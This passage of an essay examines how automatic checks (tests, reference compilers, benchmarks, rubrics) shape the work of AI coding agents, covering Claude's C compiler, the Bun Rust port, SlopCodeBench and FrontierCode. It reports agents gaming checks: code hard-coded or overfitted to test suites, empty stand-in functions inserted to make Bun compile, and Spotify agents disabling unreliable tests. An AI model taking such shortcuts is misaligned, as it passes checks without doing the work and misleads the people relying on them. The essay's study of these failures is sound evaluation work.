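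Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the kernel has 2,000 files and the new compiler gets 50 of them wrong. A kernel built entirely with the new compiler may keep failing until the agents have fixed all 50. If an agent instead compiles only a random 40 files with the new compiler, the kernel will work about 36% of the time. When it fails, the agent can halve the list of suspects with each build and find a faulty file in about six builds. Another agent with a different 40 files will probably find a different bug, so both can work at once.

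With GCC as a reference, the harness could locate faults within the kernel instead of only showing whether the whole kernel worked. Unlike ordinary differential testing, which compares the outputs of two programs, it combined the two compilers' outputs in one kernel. The method assumes that GCC compiles the kernel correctly, and it works best when each fault lies in a single file. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them required delta debugging, a systematic way of shrinking a failing set.

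### Correct programs that run slowly

The finished compiler passes 99% of the tests in most test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite, and can compile the game Doom. But the code it generates is less efficient than GCC's, even with all of the new compiler's optimisations turned on and all of GCC's off.

A weaker check on speed is one possible explanation. Carlini assigned an agent to make the compiled code efficient, but he describes no speed target comparable to the correctness tests. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) suggests counting the instructions a compiled program executes and giving the agents GCC's unoptimised output as a baseline. He guesses that Claude would then have done much better, but says he is "100% speculating".

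Carlini's report doesn't establish this explanation, and one detail in it is evidence against it. To start on an x86 processor, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code that fits within 32 kilobytes, but the new compiler's version took up more than 60 kilobytes. The agents couldn't meet this limit even though it was precise and enforced, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

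He had also given the same project to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that could pass large test suites, but that compiler couldn't build any large real project. These runs are the closest thing to a comparison in his report, and they differ in the model used.

A later Anthropic project did aim for speed. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes a sprint in August 2026 in which Claude built benchmarks and agents worked to improve the results. The times below are 75th percentiles, so three quarters of the measured loads were at least this fast.

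| What the user waits for | Before (seconds) | After (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A page ready for typing on claude.ai | 3.1 | 0.55 |
| A new Claude Code session | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A cloud session in Claude Cowork | 2.6 | 0.73 |

These are large gains, measured on what users wait for, but they don't show that a speed benchmark would have rescued the C compiler. Users had already complained that the site was slow, so there was probably a lot of waste that was easy to remove. The work was also done six months after the compiler, presumably with stronger models, and the account comes from a company describing how its own tools improved its own product.

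Speed measurements can mislead a long project too. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu had an agent work for a month on a regex engine (a program that searches text for patterns) with access to a public benchmark suite. The engine became heavily overfitted to that suite. When Luu warned the agent that he also had a held-out benchmark, the agent made the optimisations more general, but the engine still didn't beat a well-tested one on the held-out benchmark.

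### Compiler specialists look at the code

Anthropic published the compiler's source code and full history, so outsiders could check the work. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler real progress and compares it to an early textbook implementation by a strong team of students. Chris Lattner created LLVM, which many modern compilers are built on, and now heads Modular, an AI infrastructure company, so he has both expertise in compilers and a commercial interest in AI.

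Lattner also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests rather than at handling C in general. Tildes' *The Claude C Compiler*, a discussion page, quotes some of his examples. The optimiser works by rereading the generated assembly text, whereas a normal one would use an internal representation of the program. The compiler also doesn't seem to read the system's header files, which declare standard functions and are hard to process. Instead, the declarations its tests need are hard-coded. He took this as a sign that the compiler wouldn't work well beyond its test suite.

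Random testing soon found faults that the suites had missed. Regehr's research group built two tools, Csmith and YARPGen, that generate random C programs (Regehr, 2026). YARPGen works out in advance what each program should print, while Csmith relies on comparing the output of two compilers. In an early trial, the new compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

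Regehr shrank each failing YARPGen program to a few lines and asked Codex to fix the bug, with GCC and LLVM available as references. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 new programs from each tool and found no more wrong code. If the new programs are a fair sample, the failure rate on each tool's programs is very likely below 1 in 60,000. Codex went badly wrong only once, when the shrunken program was invalid C and so had no right answer.

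These results count partly against Lattner's prediction. Regehr points out that the compiler could have been too specialised for its tests to be repaired without a redesign, but that this wasn't so for the kinds of program his tools generate. A more varied oracle found the bugs, and an agent that had never worked on the compiler fixed them. But Regehr didn't try to judge whether the fixes were good in any deeper sense, and he expects more bugs in parts of C that the tools don't cover.

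One such part is invalid code. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that the compiler handled many rare features of the language but accepted invalid programs, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole records. The post attributes this to the training data, since most published source code compiles. It could also be that the tests lacked invalid programs, as with the compiler that Zhao and colleagues graded. Adding some would be an easy way to check.

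### Half a million lines in eleven days

Moving a program to another language gives agents a particularly strong oracle, because the old version still runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the largest of these projects with detailed published figures. Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig code. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was an Anthropic employee using a pre-release Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.

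About 64 agents at a time worked on the Bun port for 11 days, which cost about $165,000. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. The tests made more than a million checks on each of three operating systems. Two other agents reviewed each change, seeing only the edited code and not the writer's reasoning.

Translating Bun's files into Rust took only about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. The agents spent most of the remaining time working through failures. When they first tried to compile the code in full, the Rust compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among the agents. The agents then worked on crashes, and after that on failing tests, reducing the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days.

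When Sumner asked the agents to get all the packages to compile, they took a shortcut on a large scale, replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepted these because it checks whether code is well formed, not whether it does anything useful. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the stand-ins stopped within hours.

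The tests also produced at least one false fail. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 nested tables and required an error, because the old version would run out of memory for nested calls. The Rust version used less of that memory and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, after checking that none had been skipped. Users and developers have since found 19 regressions, all now fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, while the Rust assertion that the agents used drops it from release builds. One assertion contained a step needed by a feature that reloads web pages, so the feature worked in debug builds but broke for some users. In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the old code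 had a much larger number. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, but only big projects hit the limit.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that Sumner relied on tests that had already proved inadequate. Sumner left Zig because memory bugs kept appearing. Kelley asks why, if the suite missed those bugs, anyone should trust it to check a million new lines that no person has fully reviewed. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, so he has a stake in the dispute, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

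Sumner's own figures support Kelley on the main point. The Rust version fixes 128 bugs that occur in the last Zig version, and most of them had presumably passed the suite for some time, so the 19 regressions are a minimum. But the project also had other oracles. The Rust compiler rejects many kinds of memory error that Zig allows, and since the merge Sumner's team has tested Bun's parsers with random inputs 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. A port also has an easier standard to meet than a new program, because it only has to be as good as the old version.

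The browser project Ladybird, which doesn't sell AI, used a stricter oracle on a smaller port. Kling (2026) reported in February that he had moved about 25,000 lines of Ladybird's JavaScript engine to Rust in two weeks, steering the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The new code had to match the old code's output byte for byte, at intermediate steps as well as in final behaviour, so a difference could show up even if no test depended on it. More than 65,000 tests showed no regressions.

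Comparing intermediate steps is probably the better method, but these two projects can't show that it is. At Bun's rate of known regressions per line, a port of Ladybird's size would have had about one, so finding none would be unsurprising. Bun's regressions were also found in use, after it had passed its own test suite, while Kling's count of zero comes from test suites.

Many old programs have no test suite that could run on a version rewritten in another language. In its migration guide, Anthropic describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads a team there, moved a Python tool to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results, and Krieger treated every difference as a bug. Claude then wrote a broader test suite and ran it for four nights, fixing what broke. These later tests found problems that the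 seven scenarios had missed.

The guide advises checking that the oracle accepts the original program and rejects deliberately broken versions before relying on it. This takes little effort and can help find false passes. The guide also partly shows how much such reports leave out. Anthropic's developers had migrated ten packages in the previous month, but the guide covers only two. Krieger had also discarded the output of two complete runs before keeping the third.

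### Short, fast and reliable test output

The engineers who ran these projects agree closely on how tests should report results, perhaps more than on anything else. Long output fills the model's limited context, so Carlini's harness printed a few lines at most and wrote the rest to a file. It put each error on one line with the word ERROR and the reason, so that an agent could find it with a text search. It also calculated totals in advance.

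Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (December 2025) describes a system that changes thousands of software components without direct supervision. Its checkers turn on automatically based on the type of project. The agent runs them through a single "verify" tool and needs no information about the underlying build system. The tool returns only the most relevant error messages if a check fails, and a very short confirmation if all of them pass.

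Carlini found that Claude did not keep track of time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always ran the same sample so that it could detect regressions, but the samples differed between agents. If the samples are independent, 16 agents running 10% each cover about 81% of the tests together.

In the migrations, when the compiler ran depended on its speed. Krieger's agents ran the TypeScript compiler after every unit of work because it took seconds. Sumner banned the Rust compiler from the translation stage because it took minutes, and ran it on everything afterwards. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) explains that when tests are slow, an agent makes more changes between runs, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a failure.

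Osmani also warns that unreliable tests teach an agent to rerun them instead of fixing the code. If each of 200 tests fails by accident once in 200 runs, correct code will fail the suite 63% of the time. Rerunning the suite is then sensible, but the agent will also do it when the failure is real.

Osmani works on Claude Code at Anthropic, where Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. He recommends three kinds of test:

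- End-to-end tests go through a whole task as a user would, such as buying something from a shop. He would choose these first, because they are hard to pass with a broken feature and can show the step that failed, with a screenshot.
- Property tests try thousands of generated inputs against a rule, for instance that decoding an encoded file gives back the original.
- Differential tests suit migrations, with random inputs or real traffic. The team has to filter out harmless differences, such as spacing, and keep a list of intended ones.

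This is sensible advice, but it comes from a company that benefits when people delegate more work to its product. The only figure he gives is an improvement of "up to 10 points" when a separate grader checked Claude's work in an internal test on generating files. He doesn't give the average or the number of tasks, so the figure is hard to interpret.

Spotify worries most about changes that pass every automatic check but are still wrong, because reviewers can't easily spot them among thousands of others. Agents sometimes did work nobody had asked for, including disabling unreliable tests, so Spotify added a language model that runs after the ordinary checks and compares each change with the original request. The model vetoes about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrects its work in half of those.

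Spotify hadn't evaluated the judge, so some of the vetoes may have blocked good work. Its engineers also write that agents often produce code that doesn't work without these feedback loops. This claim bears directly on the value of oracles, but the engineers built the system they are assessing, and they give no figures for the agents without it.

### Two informal comparisons

Regehr describes one task with and without an oracle. When a compiler optimises a program, it derives facts about values without running the code. If two numbers are known to be even, for example, it can derive that their sum is even. A transfer function is a rule for deriving such facts. It is sound if it never derives a false fact, and precise if it derives as many true ones as possible.

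Regehr found Codex on its own "not bad" at writing these functions, "but not great". He then gave it tools that checked soundness and measured precision, and it wrote better functions than any he had seen in LLVM or from his group's own automatic methods. Both tools matter because a useless function that derives nothing would pass the soundness check, and an unsound one that guesses freely might look precise. He set no limit on length, and the functions came out rather long. Regehr gives no numbers, so this is an expert's impression rather than an experiment, but it compares the same agent with and without the tools on the same kind of task.

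Newer models may need less of this help on some tasks. *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* repeats Luu's Zstd experiment with a model released after most of the projects above. GPT-5.6 had passed every hidden test in about 63% of runs at medium effort, for $3.50 a run. GPT-6 Astra did so in over 99% of runs, for $1 a run, almost regardless of which testing technique Luu asked for. As in the first experiment, every agent could run its own code. On a much harder task, writing a version of the document converter Pandoc, no technique produced a fully correct program, even after about 14 rounds of work.

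## Which kinds of programming task can be checked automatically

The long projects all had an existing program or a large test suite to check against. Much everyday programming has neither. When a manager asks for a less confusing settings page, no test fails before the change and passes after it, and there is nothing useful to time. How far the results for speed-ups and ports apply to such work depends on how much of it an agent can check automatically.

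### Verifier's law

Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that ease of checking predicts which tasks AI will master. Some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. A few are harder to check than to do. For example, a diet of bison and broccoli is quick to propose, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

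Wei, an AI researcher, calls his prediction "verifier's law": the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scale: a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
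- Graded reward: the check can rank solutions instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

The argument depends on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anyone who can score attempts easily can train a model on the task. Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key or a good set of tests.

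His evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved them. Nearly all the popular ones have every property on his list except graded reward. But he says a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. These benchmarks therefore include very few tasks that are hard to check, so they can't show how well AI does on such tasks.

He also seems too optimistic when he writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether a stranger can read private messages or whether the site will fail under heavy traffic.

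### A check in training and a check in a loop

Wei's law concerns training, which changes the model. In a coding agent's loop, the model is already trained, and a test result changes only what it reads next. Wei's main example, Google's AlphaEvolve, is closer to such a loop. It has language models propose programs, scores each program automatically and builds on the best ones. A typical problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Wei points out that such a system doesn't have to do well on new problems, because the only goal is to find one good answer to one unsolved problem.

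The five properties don't matter equally in a loop. An occasional false pass does more harm there than in training, where it is one misleading score among thousands, because it can end the work. The speed of the check limits how many edits an agent can test within its budget. Scale matters little to a single agent, though a team like the sixteen agents that wrote the C compiler has to run many checks at once. Graded reward may matter more in a loop than in training. Wei notes that trainers can turn pass-or-fail results into a graded score by averaging over many examples, but an agent repairing a single program can't do this.

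The list omits diagnosis, perhaps because a training score is usually just a number. An agent can read an error message or a profile and act on it. Profiles made a large difference when agents had to speed up code.

Training against an oracle may also reduce the need for one later. A model that has practised on thousands of bugs with tests may have learned to avoid the mistakes that tests expose, even when it can't run tests. This could partly explain why agents fixed nearly as many bugs when Lin and colleagues banned them from running tests. That explanation is a guess, because the experiment didn't vary the models' training.

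### Programs that must work on every input

A common objection to arguments like Wei's is that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. The belief that checking is easier comes largely from problems such as sudokus and equations, where a good answer is easy to recognise. Computer scientists group such problems into a class called NP because their answers are easy to check, so these problems don't show that checking is easier in general.

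Checking a program can be harder than writing one. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Checking is harder here because the checker has to handle any program it is given, while the writer needs only one that stops. The same difficulty occurs whenever a program has to behave correctly on every input.

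The usual reply is that nobody needs to check arbitrary programs. A user can reject code that is hard to follow and ask for something simpler, or require evidence that the code is correct. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that the result has exactly two prime factors is very hard without being given the primes. The writer of a program often has information that the checker would otherwise have to rediscover, so a harness can require the agent to submit it. Ye and colleagues, for example, required agents to submit a proof with each faster function.

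An agent can show that a program has a security hole by demonstrating the attack. Showing that a program has no holes is harder because the claim covers every possible attack, and finding and fixing ten holes doesn't rule out an eleventh. Engineers often avoid the problem by restricting what a program accepts. For example, many websites don't let users post raw HTML, the language of web pages, because it can hide harmful code. They accept a simpler format that software can more easily make safe.

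A proof can cover every input, but writing the formal statement to prove can take as much work as writing the program.

### Eight kinds of task

Much of the recent evidence on tasks that are hard to check comes from three benchmarks. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own code through a series of new requirements. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) grades whether a project's maintainer, who decides what goes into it, would merge an agent's change. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on answering questions about code, writing tests and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

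The table groups programming tasks by the oracles that can check them. The costs are rough estimates for a mid-sized project and exclude building the oracle.

| Task | Best available oracle | Main false passes | Cost per run | Recent results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code with its behaviour fixed | The old version, timings and a profile | Stored answers; gains only on the timed workload | Seconds to minutes | GPT-5.1 with full feedback reached expert level on 39% of GSO tasks |
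| Porting or migrating | The old program and its tests | Behaviour that no test reaches | Minutes to an hour | Agents ported Bun's half a million lines in 11 days, with 19 known regressions |
| Fixing a reproducible bug | A test that fails on the old code, plus the existing tests | A test that shares the patch's misreading | Seconds to minutes | GPT-5.6 with its own tests resolved 62% of SWE-bench Pro |
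| Building to a published standard | An official test suite or an existing implementation | Invalid input; rare combinations of features | Minutes to hours | GPT-6 Astra passed every hidden Zstd test in over 99% of runs |
| Adding a feature from a prose request | Tests that someone writes from the request, plus review | Requirements that nobody wrote down | Minutes, plus a person's time | Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 |
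| Security | Known attacks, random inputs, sometimes a proof | Any attack that nobody tried | Hours to weeks | An agent found a hole in a real project's code during an audit |
| Code that is easy to maintain | Later changes to the same code; until then, reviewers and code metrics | Tidy code that resists the next change | Cents for a model's review, months for the real answer | The best agent fully passed 14.8% of SlopCodeBench's steps |
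| Design and usability | People trying the product | A good first impression | Days to weeks | Claude Fable 5.2 leads a ranking for building 3D scenes |

When an agent speeds up or ports existing code, or implements a published standard, a source of correct answers exists before it starts. A bug report usually includes at least one example of incorrect output, and sometimes the correct output too. For a new feature, someone has to decide what the correct answers are. People may still disagree about maintainability and design after seeing the result.

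The classes are rough. A crash that happens once a month under heavy traffic is a bug, but an agent can't easily write a test that fails because of it. One request can also fall into several classes. For example, a new payment page has to be secure and usable as well as correct.

The last column can't show that success falls as checking gets harder, because the rows use different standards for success and mostly different models. Matching an expert's speed-up, for example, is more demanding than fixing a bug.

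The only evidence for security is an anecdote. When Cognition had agents audit the tasks in its benchmark, one agent found a vulnerability in the original project's implementation. People reviewed the finding before Cognition reported it to the maintainers. Finding a particular vulnerability is easier than writing code without any, and this example does not show whether agents do the latter.

EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) covers a design benchmark of 55 tasks that ask for interactive 3D scenes. Elo ratings summarise head-to-head comparisons, and Fable 5.2's 67-point lead over the next model means its scenes should win about 60% of comparisons with that model. The ratings rank models without measuring their scenes against a fixed standard, so the winning scene may still be poor, and an agent working alone can't use the rating to decide when its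 work is good enough.

### Agents that extend their own code

Code is maintainable if people can change it later without much trouble, so the true test comes when someone changes it. SlopCodeBench simulates some of these later changes with 36 problems, each with three to eight steps. At every step the agent gets a new specification and its own code from the step before, but no record of the earlier conversation.

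In one problem the agent writes a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. The second must also handle JavaScript and C++, the third must match patterns in the structure of the code, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python into every part of the first version has to rewrite much of it later. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so they don't show the agent how to organise the code. Agents never see the test suite or its results.

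GPT-5.5 did best of 15 models, but no model got through a whole problem. GPT-5.5 passed every test, old and new, on 14.8% of the 196 steps. That figure is low partly because a single failed test is enough to fail a step. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover what the specification states or shows, on 66.8% of steps, and all tests of the new requirements on 28.1%. So on roughly 13% of steps, it got the new feature right but failed a test from an earlier step.

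Ordinary tests produce all of these figures. To judge the code itself, for which there is no such oracle, Orlanski and colleagues use two formulas. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. "Erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. They measure a function's complexity by counting the routes through it, which is one plus the number of decisions such as `if` statements and loops. A function's weight is then

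weight = routes × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the weight of all functions with more than ten routes, divided by the weight of all functions.

For example, a program might have one function with 30 routes and 100 lines, which has a weight of 30 × √100 = 300. It might also have ten small functions with 4 routes and 25 lines each, which have a weight of 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 in total. Erosion is then 300/500, or 0.6.

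Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical blocks of code, where a programmer would normally write one helper function. Across all models, the average cost of a step more than doubled from the beginning of a problem to the end, although the agents changed a much smaller share of the code in the later steps.

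Orlanski and colleagues computed the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects. Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, against 0.34 and 0.19 for the projects. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects, so rising erosion isn't unique to agents' code. Comparing the levels is fairer than comparing the growth rates, because one step of a problem and the gap between two sampled commits are different amounts of work. Even the comparison of levels is imperfect, because the agents' programs were new and written in a few hours, while the projects are code that people chose to publish and maintain.

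The formulas are repeatable and take almost no compute, but it is less certain that they measure maintainability. Some of the 137 patterns come from complaints on social media. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid, the erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, but the share of steps with a fully correct new feature also fell, from 28.1% to 24.0%. If eroded code were the main reason that later steps fail, cleaner code should have raised that share. Part of the drop could be luck, since the baseline was the model's best run without the instructions. Eight steps may also be too few for bad structure to do much harm.

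The measures would become even less reliable if an agent could see and optimize for them. In the made-up program, the agent could split the large function into four 25-line pieces with eight or nine routes each. Erosion would drop from 0.6 to zero, even if the splits were arbitrary and made the function harder to follow.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

FrontierCode relies on human judgement but collects it in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), published by the company Cognition, describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain. Each developer also wrote down what a change must do before they would accept it. They spent more than 40 hours per task, or over 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks in the first version.

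The grading combines several oracles:

- Hidden tests check that the change works and breaks nothing else.
- A reverse test runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. ExecCritic uses the same rule.
- A scope check limits which files the agent may touch and how much it may add.
- A language model reads the change and judges matters such as readability against written criteria.

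For open-ended tasks, another language model adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent chose. This should keep the tests from rejecting correct code over a name, as happened in SWE-bench Verified, where a correct fix failed unless it had a function called `get_annotation`. A careless adaptation could presumably also let incorrect code pass.

Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and other changes earn a weighted share of the remaining points. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that an agent scores zero if it looks up the solution online.

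Version 2.0, from October 2026, has larger tasks and more blockers, and puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent should work out for itself. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. This is an average score, not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. Since no change can score more than 100% and any failed blocker means zero, at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's attempts must have met every blocker.

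The rubric can catch faults that tests miss. In one task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so tests of the output would still pass. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainer made this requirement a blocker, and Opus 4.8 consistently failed it.

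Lu and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics are subjective and describe several precautions. Each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the rubric rejects it. The author must also write four solutions of different quality whose scores spread across the range. A Cognition researcher reviews every task. These steps resemble the advice in Anthropic's migration guide to test an oracle on good and broken programs first.

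Cognition reports that FrontierCode has 81% fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro, though elsewhere in the same post it applies that figure to false positives and false negatives together. It doesn't report how often a second maintainer of the same project would agree with the rubric, which would be more useful to know. Another maintainer might well have merged the `LOG_WARNING` change with a comment. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin. It keeps the tasks private, which stops models from memorising the answers but also prevents outsiders from examining the rubrics. Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

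The standard may be stricter than ordinary practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change in the original project, often because reviewers had found edge cases that the original missed. So a fair number of the changes maintainers accepted might not pass. The scores are probably more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much of agents' work a typical project would accept.

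A user can't spend 40 hours writing criteria for a change that takes an afternoon. But the scope check, the reverse test and the style rules take much less time, and a team can reuse them across tasks.

### Turning a wish into conditions

People can often make a request easier to check by deciding what they want before the agent starts. Lhotka (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, gives "make the login page better" as an example of a request that neither the agent nor the user can check. He recommends writing down what "done" means, including any targets for speed, memory or cost, because the agent will otherwise probably ignore them.

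Lhotka doesn't work the example through, but it might go as follows. The team first asks why anyone wants a better page. Suppose users complain that it loads slowly, that it clears the form after a mistake, and that it doesn't work without a mouse. The request then becomes:

| Complaint or risk | Condition | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The page is slow | A user can type within one second in 95 of 100 loads on a simulated cheap phone | Timing |
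| A mistake clears the form | After a wrong password, the email address is still there and a message appears beside the password field | Browser test |
| The page needs a mouse | A script can log in with the keyboard alone, and an accessibility checker finds no errors | Browser test |
| Clearer messages could help attackers | The message is the same for a wrong password and an unknown email address | Comparison of two runs |
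| The change could break something else | All existing login tests pass, and only files for the login page change | Tests and scope check |

An agent can now run a script that opens the page in a browser, see which conditions fail and try again. Most of these checks take seconds. Comparing the error messages is a small metamorphic test, because it doesn't require agreement on the right wording. Lhotka prefers to test through a command-line tool that runs the same code as the page, because this is faster and breaks less often. That would work for the error messages, but it would miss a login button that is off the edge of the screen.

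He also suggests having the agent draft the conditions and a person correct them, which is quicker than writing them from scratch. The person's corrections matter a great deal because no later step brings in anyone else's understanding of the request.

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a better login page. The agent could show the form within a second but leave the button unresponsive for three more, and still pass the timing check. It could also meet every condition with a page so ugly that people suspect a scam. The conditions also rule out some good ideas. The best login page might email each user a link instead of asking for a password, but the existing tests require a password. The team may also have picked the wrong complaints to address, since most people who give up might do so because they can't find the link to reset their password.

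A better oracle for the original wish would be the share of people who log in at the first attempt. The team could measure it by showing the old page to some users and the new page to others. But if 90% succeed now, reliably detecting a rise to 91% takes about 13,500 people for each version. Testing 20 of an agent's versions this way would take more than 250,000 people. The conditions that are quick to check are therefore useful for the loop, and the team can save the user test for the one version it plans to release.

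### Other reasons for success on checkable tasks

Agents might do well on easily checked tasks because the instructions are clear, rather than because there is a check to run. People have to decide what they want before they can write a check, so these tasks tend to come with clear instructions. Cognition gives an example from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent has to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for networks. The prompt lists what the agent may leave out, names the exact version to match and sets the target at 5,000 times the original speed. FrontierCode's prompts are deliberately short, about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's. A lower score on FrontierCode may therefore come from vaguer instructions, harder tasks or the lack of a check that the agent can run.

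The experiments that held the instructions fixed suggest that clear instructions can account for much of an agent's success. Agents under the test ban had good bug reports and resolved most of the tasks. On speed-up tasks, the instructions were just as clear, but better feedback still made a large difference.

Familiarity with a task could also help a model succeed. Published standards and popular libraries are easy to check against, but they also appear many times in the public code that models are trained on, while a company's own billing rules do not. Wei's law makes the effect of the oracle in the loop even harder to isolate, because companies can train models more easily on checkable tasks. A model may then succeed because of oracles used in its training, even if the one in the loop adds little.

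Agents also appear less successful on hard-to-check tasks when the grading is strict. In SWE Atlas, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks on tests alone. Raghavendra and colleagues also had a language model grade the work against rubrics, which included whether the agent had removed the code it replaced. Models met the required rubric items 15 to 40 percentage points less often than they passed the tests, although both checks graded the same work. Rubrics can also be wrong, but three experts had audited these and dropped the items that at least two of them found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

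Agents can fail even at tasks that are easy to check automatically. Luu could grade the Pandoc project automatically, but no agent produced a fully correct program. SlopCodeBench's solve rates come entirely from automatic tests, and the highest is 14.8%. But the agents couldn't run those tests while they worked, so the result fits the idea that an oracle helps only if the agent can see its output.

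Scores have also risen on work that tests cannot fully grade. In June 2026 the best model scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks in the first version of FrontierCode. By October the best score on a revised version was 54.6%. The two scores are not exactly comparable because of the revision, but progress has clearly not been limited to tasks with a simple verdict. Wei could reply that the rubrics have made these tasks checkable, and that companies can now train against similar rubrics. It would be hard to refute that reply with a benchmark, because every benchmark needs some way to recognise success.
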